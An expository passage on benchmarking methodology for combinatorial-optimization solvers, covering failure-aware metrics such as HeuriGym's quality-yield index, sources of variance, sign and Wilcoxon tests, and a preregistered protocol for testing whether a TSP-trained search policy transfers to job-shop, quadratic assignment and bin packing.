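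Reporting each domain separately is safest. If a paper also gives an overall average, it should weight the domains equally. Otherwise, a domain with 200 library instances will count 20 times as much as one with 10.

### Counting failures

Some solvers return invalid solutions or none at all, and papers often average the gap over valid solutions only. Suppose solver A solves eight easy instances with a gap of 5 per cent and two hard ones with a gap of 20 per cent. Solver B gives the same answers on the easy instances and fails on the hard ones. A's average gap is 8 per cent and B's is 5 per cent, so B scores better even though it solved fewer instances.

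*VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the text-only language-model solver from the clustered-map test, before and after reinforcement learning. On orienteering, reinforcement learning raised the share of valid solutions from 54 to 92 per cent, but the average gap also rose, from 2.32 to 4.25 per cent. The gap could have risen only because the solver found valid solutions to more instances. If the gaps on the first 54 per cent stayed the same, an average gap of 7 per cent on the newly solved instances would explain the whole increase. Judged by the gap alone, the extra training did harm, even though most users would prefer a route 7 per cent worse than the best to no valid route.

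*HeuriGym* handles this by measuring quality and yield separately and then combining them. For a problem with costs to minimise,

quality = the average of min(1, expert's cost / solver's cost) over valid solutions,
yield = valid solutions / all instances,
quality-yield index = 2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield).

In the example, if the expert's solutions are the reference, A has a quality of 0.929 and a yield of 1, for an index of 0.963. B has a slightly higher quality, 0.952, but a yield of only 0.8, so its index is 0.870 and A now correctly ranks above B.

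A bad solver can still score well on the index. A program that always returns valid solutions at twice the expert's cost scores 0.67, while the best language model in the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.62. The cap at 1 also hides any improvement on the expert. *HeuriGym* therefore adds separate quality and yield scores for each problem. Sampling programs more randomly raised quality but lowered yield.

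Yield is especially important for heuristics that a language model writes for an unfamiliar problem. HSEvo, ReEvo and EoH had mostly produced short programs for problems such as TSP and bin packing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored about 0.45 on *HeuriGym*, while the same model scored 0.62 when it revised its own program after seeing the errors. *HeuriGym* attributes the three systems' results mainly to their failure to use error messages. A test on bin packing instances alone would probably have missed this weakness.

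Another remedy is to keep the average gap as the measure but, whenever the solver fails, substitute the solution of a simple rule that always finds one. If that rule has a gap of 30 per cent on the two hard instances, B's average becomes 10 per cent, worse than A's 8 per cent. Yan and colleagues also report the share of instances solved to within 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the reference, which a solver cannot improve by failing.

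### Worst cases and time curves

Averages also hide rare but severe failures, such as the poor tours a network built on its worst TSPLib50 maps. Accorsi and colleagues suggest adding the best and worst gaps to the results table and charting the average gap over time.

The primal integral condenses such a chart into one number, the area under the curve. Suppose solver X has a gap of 20 per cent for 10 seconds and 2 per cent for the next 20, while solver Y has a gap of 5 per cent throughout. X's area is 20 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 240 and Y's is 5 × 30 = 150. Y is better for someone who may have to stop early, although X gives a better solution to someone who can wait. Results for exact solvers also need to include the time at which the solver found its final solution, because it may spend most of a run proving that the solution is optimal.

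Johnson objects to tables that list only the best result of several runs. The best result is harder to reproduce than the average, and the table usually gives the time for only one run. If users are likely to run a solver five times and keep the best solution, the study should report the expected best of five runs and the total time for all five.

### Instances, solver seeds and training runs

Comparison results can vary by chance because of the test instances chosen, the solver's random choices while running, and randomness in training. Many papers measure none of these effects. *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (2025) reports averages without error bars, "as is common in combinatorial optimization". *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) explains that neural solvers typically run deterministically. This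 removes randomness while the solver runs, but another training run would still produce different weights.

With R training runs, N instances and K solver seeds per instance, the variance of the average gap is roughly

σ²(training) / R + σ²(instances) / N + σ²(seeds) / (R × N × K),

where each σ is the standard deviation from one source. Suppose these are 2 points for training runs, 5 for instances and 1 for seeds. One network tested once on 10,000 instances has a standard error of 2.0 points, almost all of it from training. Five networks, each tested three times on 100 instances, have a standard error of 1.0 with less than a sixth as many solver runs. A huge test set cannot make up for a single training run.

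*Stabilized Best-of-K Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports results from three training runs instead of the planned six, and is unusually careful in calling them a repeated observation rather than a confirmation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, including the hyperparameter search, which required training 45,900 networks.

Johnson recommends testing every algorithm on the same instances. Suppose each solver's gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across instances, but the difference between two solvers' gaps on the same instance has a standard deviation of only 1 point. The standard error of the average difference is then 2.8 points with 25 separate instances for each solver, and 0.2 points with 25 shared instances.

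### Ten wins in fourteen, seven in seven

GEAKG, the search procedure learned on TSP, beat iterated local search on 10 of 14 job-shop instances. The sign test asks how often a result at least this lopsided would occur if each method had an even chance of winning every instance. The probability of 10 or more wins in 14 is

(1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 1,471 / 16,384 = 0.090.

The two-sided p-value is 0.18, which includes the equal chance of the other method winning 10 or more. Results like this are common when two methods are equally good.

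GEAKG also won on all seven instances with at least 150 operations. The two-sided p-value for seven wins in seven is 2 / 2⁷ = 0.016, which looks much stronger but is valid only if someone chose the limit of 150 before seeing the results. If a researcher can split the results into ten separate groups of seven, by size, age, number of machines and so on, there is a 15 per cent chance that one method will win every instance in at least one group, even if the methods are equally good. Real subgroups overlap, so the exact correction is hard to work out. Chacón Sartori and colleagues sensibly describe the size pattern as a trend rather than a threshold rule.

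To test this on new data, researchers could fix the limit at 150 operations, then generate 20 new instances above it and run both methods on each. If GEAKG won on at least 15, the p-value would be 0.041 or less. GEAKG would pass this test 99 per cent of the time if its true chance of winning on each instance were 90 per cent, but only 42 per cent of the time if it were 70 per cent, so detecting a smaller advantage would require more instances.

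The sign test also ignores the size of each win. Accorsi and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight. It gives a p-value of about 0.025 for GEAKG's percentage differences on all 14 instances, compared with 0.18 from the sign test. The overall job-shop result is stronger than the count of wins suggests, but a researcher who picks the test after seeing the results can choose between the two p-values. Neither reflects variation in training, because all 14 results come from a single snapshot.

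A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. In Accorsi and colleagues' example, two vehicle-routing solvers have average gaps of 0.11 and 0.19 per cent. The p-value is below 0.00001, yet few users would notice the difference.

### A protocol for a policy trained on TSP

Hooker distinguishes competitive tests, which show which algorithm wins, from controlled tests, which change one factor at a time to find out why. The protocol below is mainly a controlled test. The policy is a neural network that chooses which operator to apply next in a search over orderings. Its inputs describe the progress of the search, so it can run on job-shop scheduling, quadratic assignment and bin packing. For job-shop scheduling, the decoder is a dispatcher that turns an ordering into a schedule. For bin packing, the decoder puts each item in turn into the first bin with enough room.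 All arms of the test that search over orderings use these same decoders.

1. Train seven networks on TSP from different random starting weights. Choose all settings on TSP and linear ordering.
2. Publish the full plan before running anything on the targets. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) offers a good model: it fixed its endpoints before seeing the corresponding results, and recorded for each amendment which way it moved the decision criteria.
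3. Generate 60 new test instances per target, 20 at each of three sizes, and report library instances separately. Arms that train or tune on the target use a separate design set, with equal numbers of tuning trials.
4. Run every arm three times per instance, for 300 seconds on one processor thread. Record the best solution after 3, 30 and 300 seconds and the number of solutions tested. The main result is the one at 30 seconds.

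| Arm | Versions per target |
|---|---|
| TSP-trained policy, unchanged | 7 |
| The same networks before training (the floor) | 7 |
| Same architecture trained on the target (the specialist) | 7 |
| TSP-trained policy after fine-tuning | 7 |
| Simple local search written for the target | 1 |
| Best classical solver, chosen and tuned on the design set | 1 |

This comes to 16,200 runs and 1,350 thread-hours, or about 21 hours on a machine with 64 threads, plus the time for training.

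The main measure is the average gap on each target, with any failure replaced by a simple rule's solution. The report should also give the yield, the recovered fraction, the average over the worst six instances and the curves over time. Breaking the results down by size and time limit would show whether the policy helps only when an ordinary search runs out of time.

For each target, the main test compares every trained network with the same network before training. Testing three targets gives three chances of a lucky result, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual p-value limit of 0.05 by three, giving 0.017. A target passes if all seven trained networks beat their untrained versions (p = 0.016), but not if only six do (p = 0.125). With only three training runs, even three wins would give a p-value of 0.25.

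The plan must also state what would count as evidence against transfer. A reasonable rule uses a 95 per cent interval for the recovered fraction, calculated by resampling both training runs and instances. If the whole interval lies below 0.1, TSP training contributed too little to matter on that target, even if all seven networks improved slightly. If all seven do worse than before training, the result is negative transfer. If the interval is wide and the seven networks do not all change in the same direction, the question remains open. Before the final test, researchers should check on the design set that the specialist clearly beats the floor.

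Each pass or fail result applies to one target domain. Passing only on quadratic assignment, which includes TSP as a special case, is much weaker evidence of generalization than passing on bin packing.
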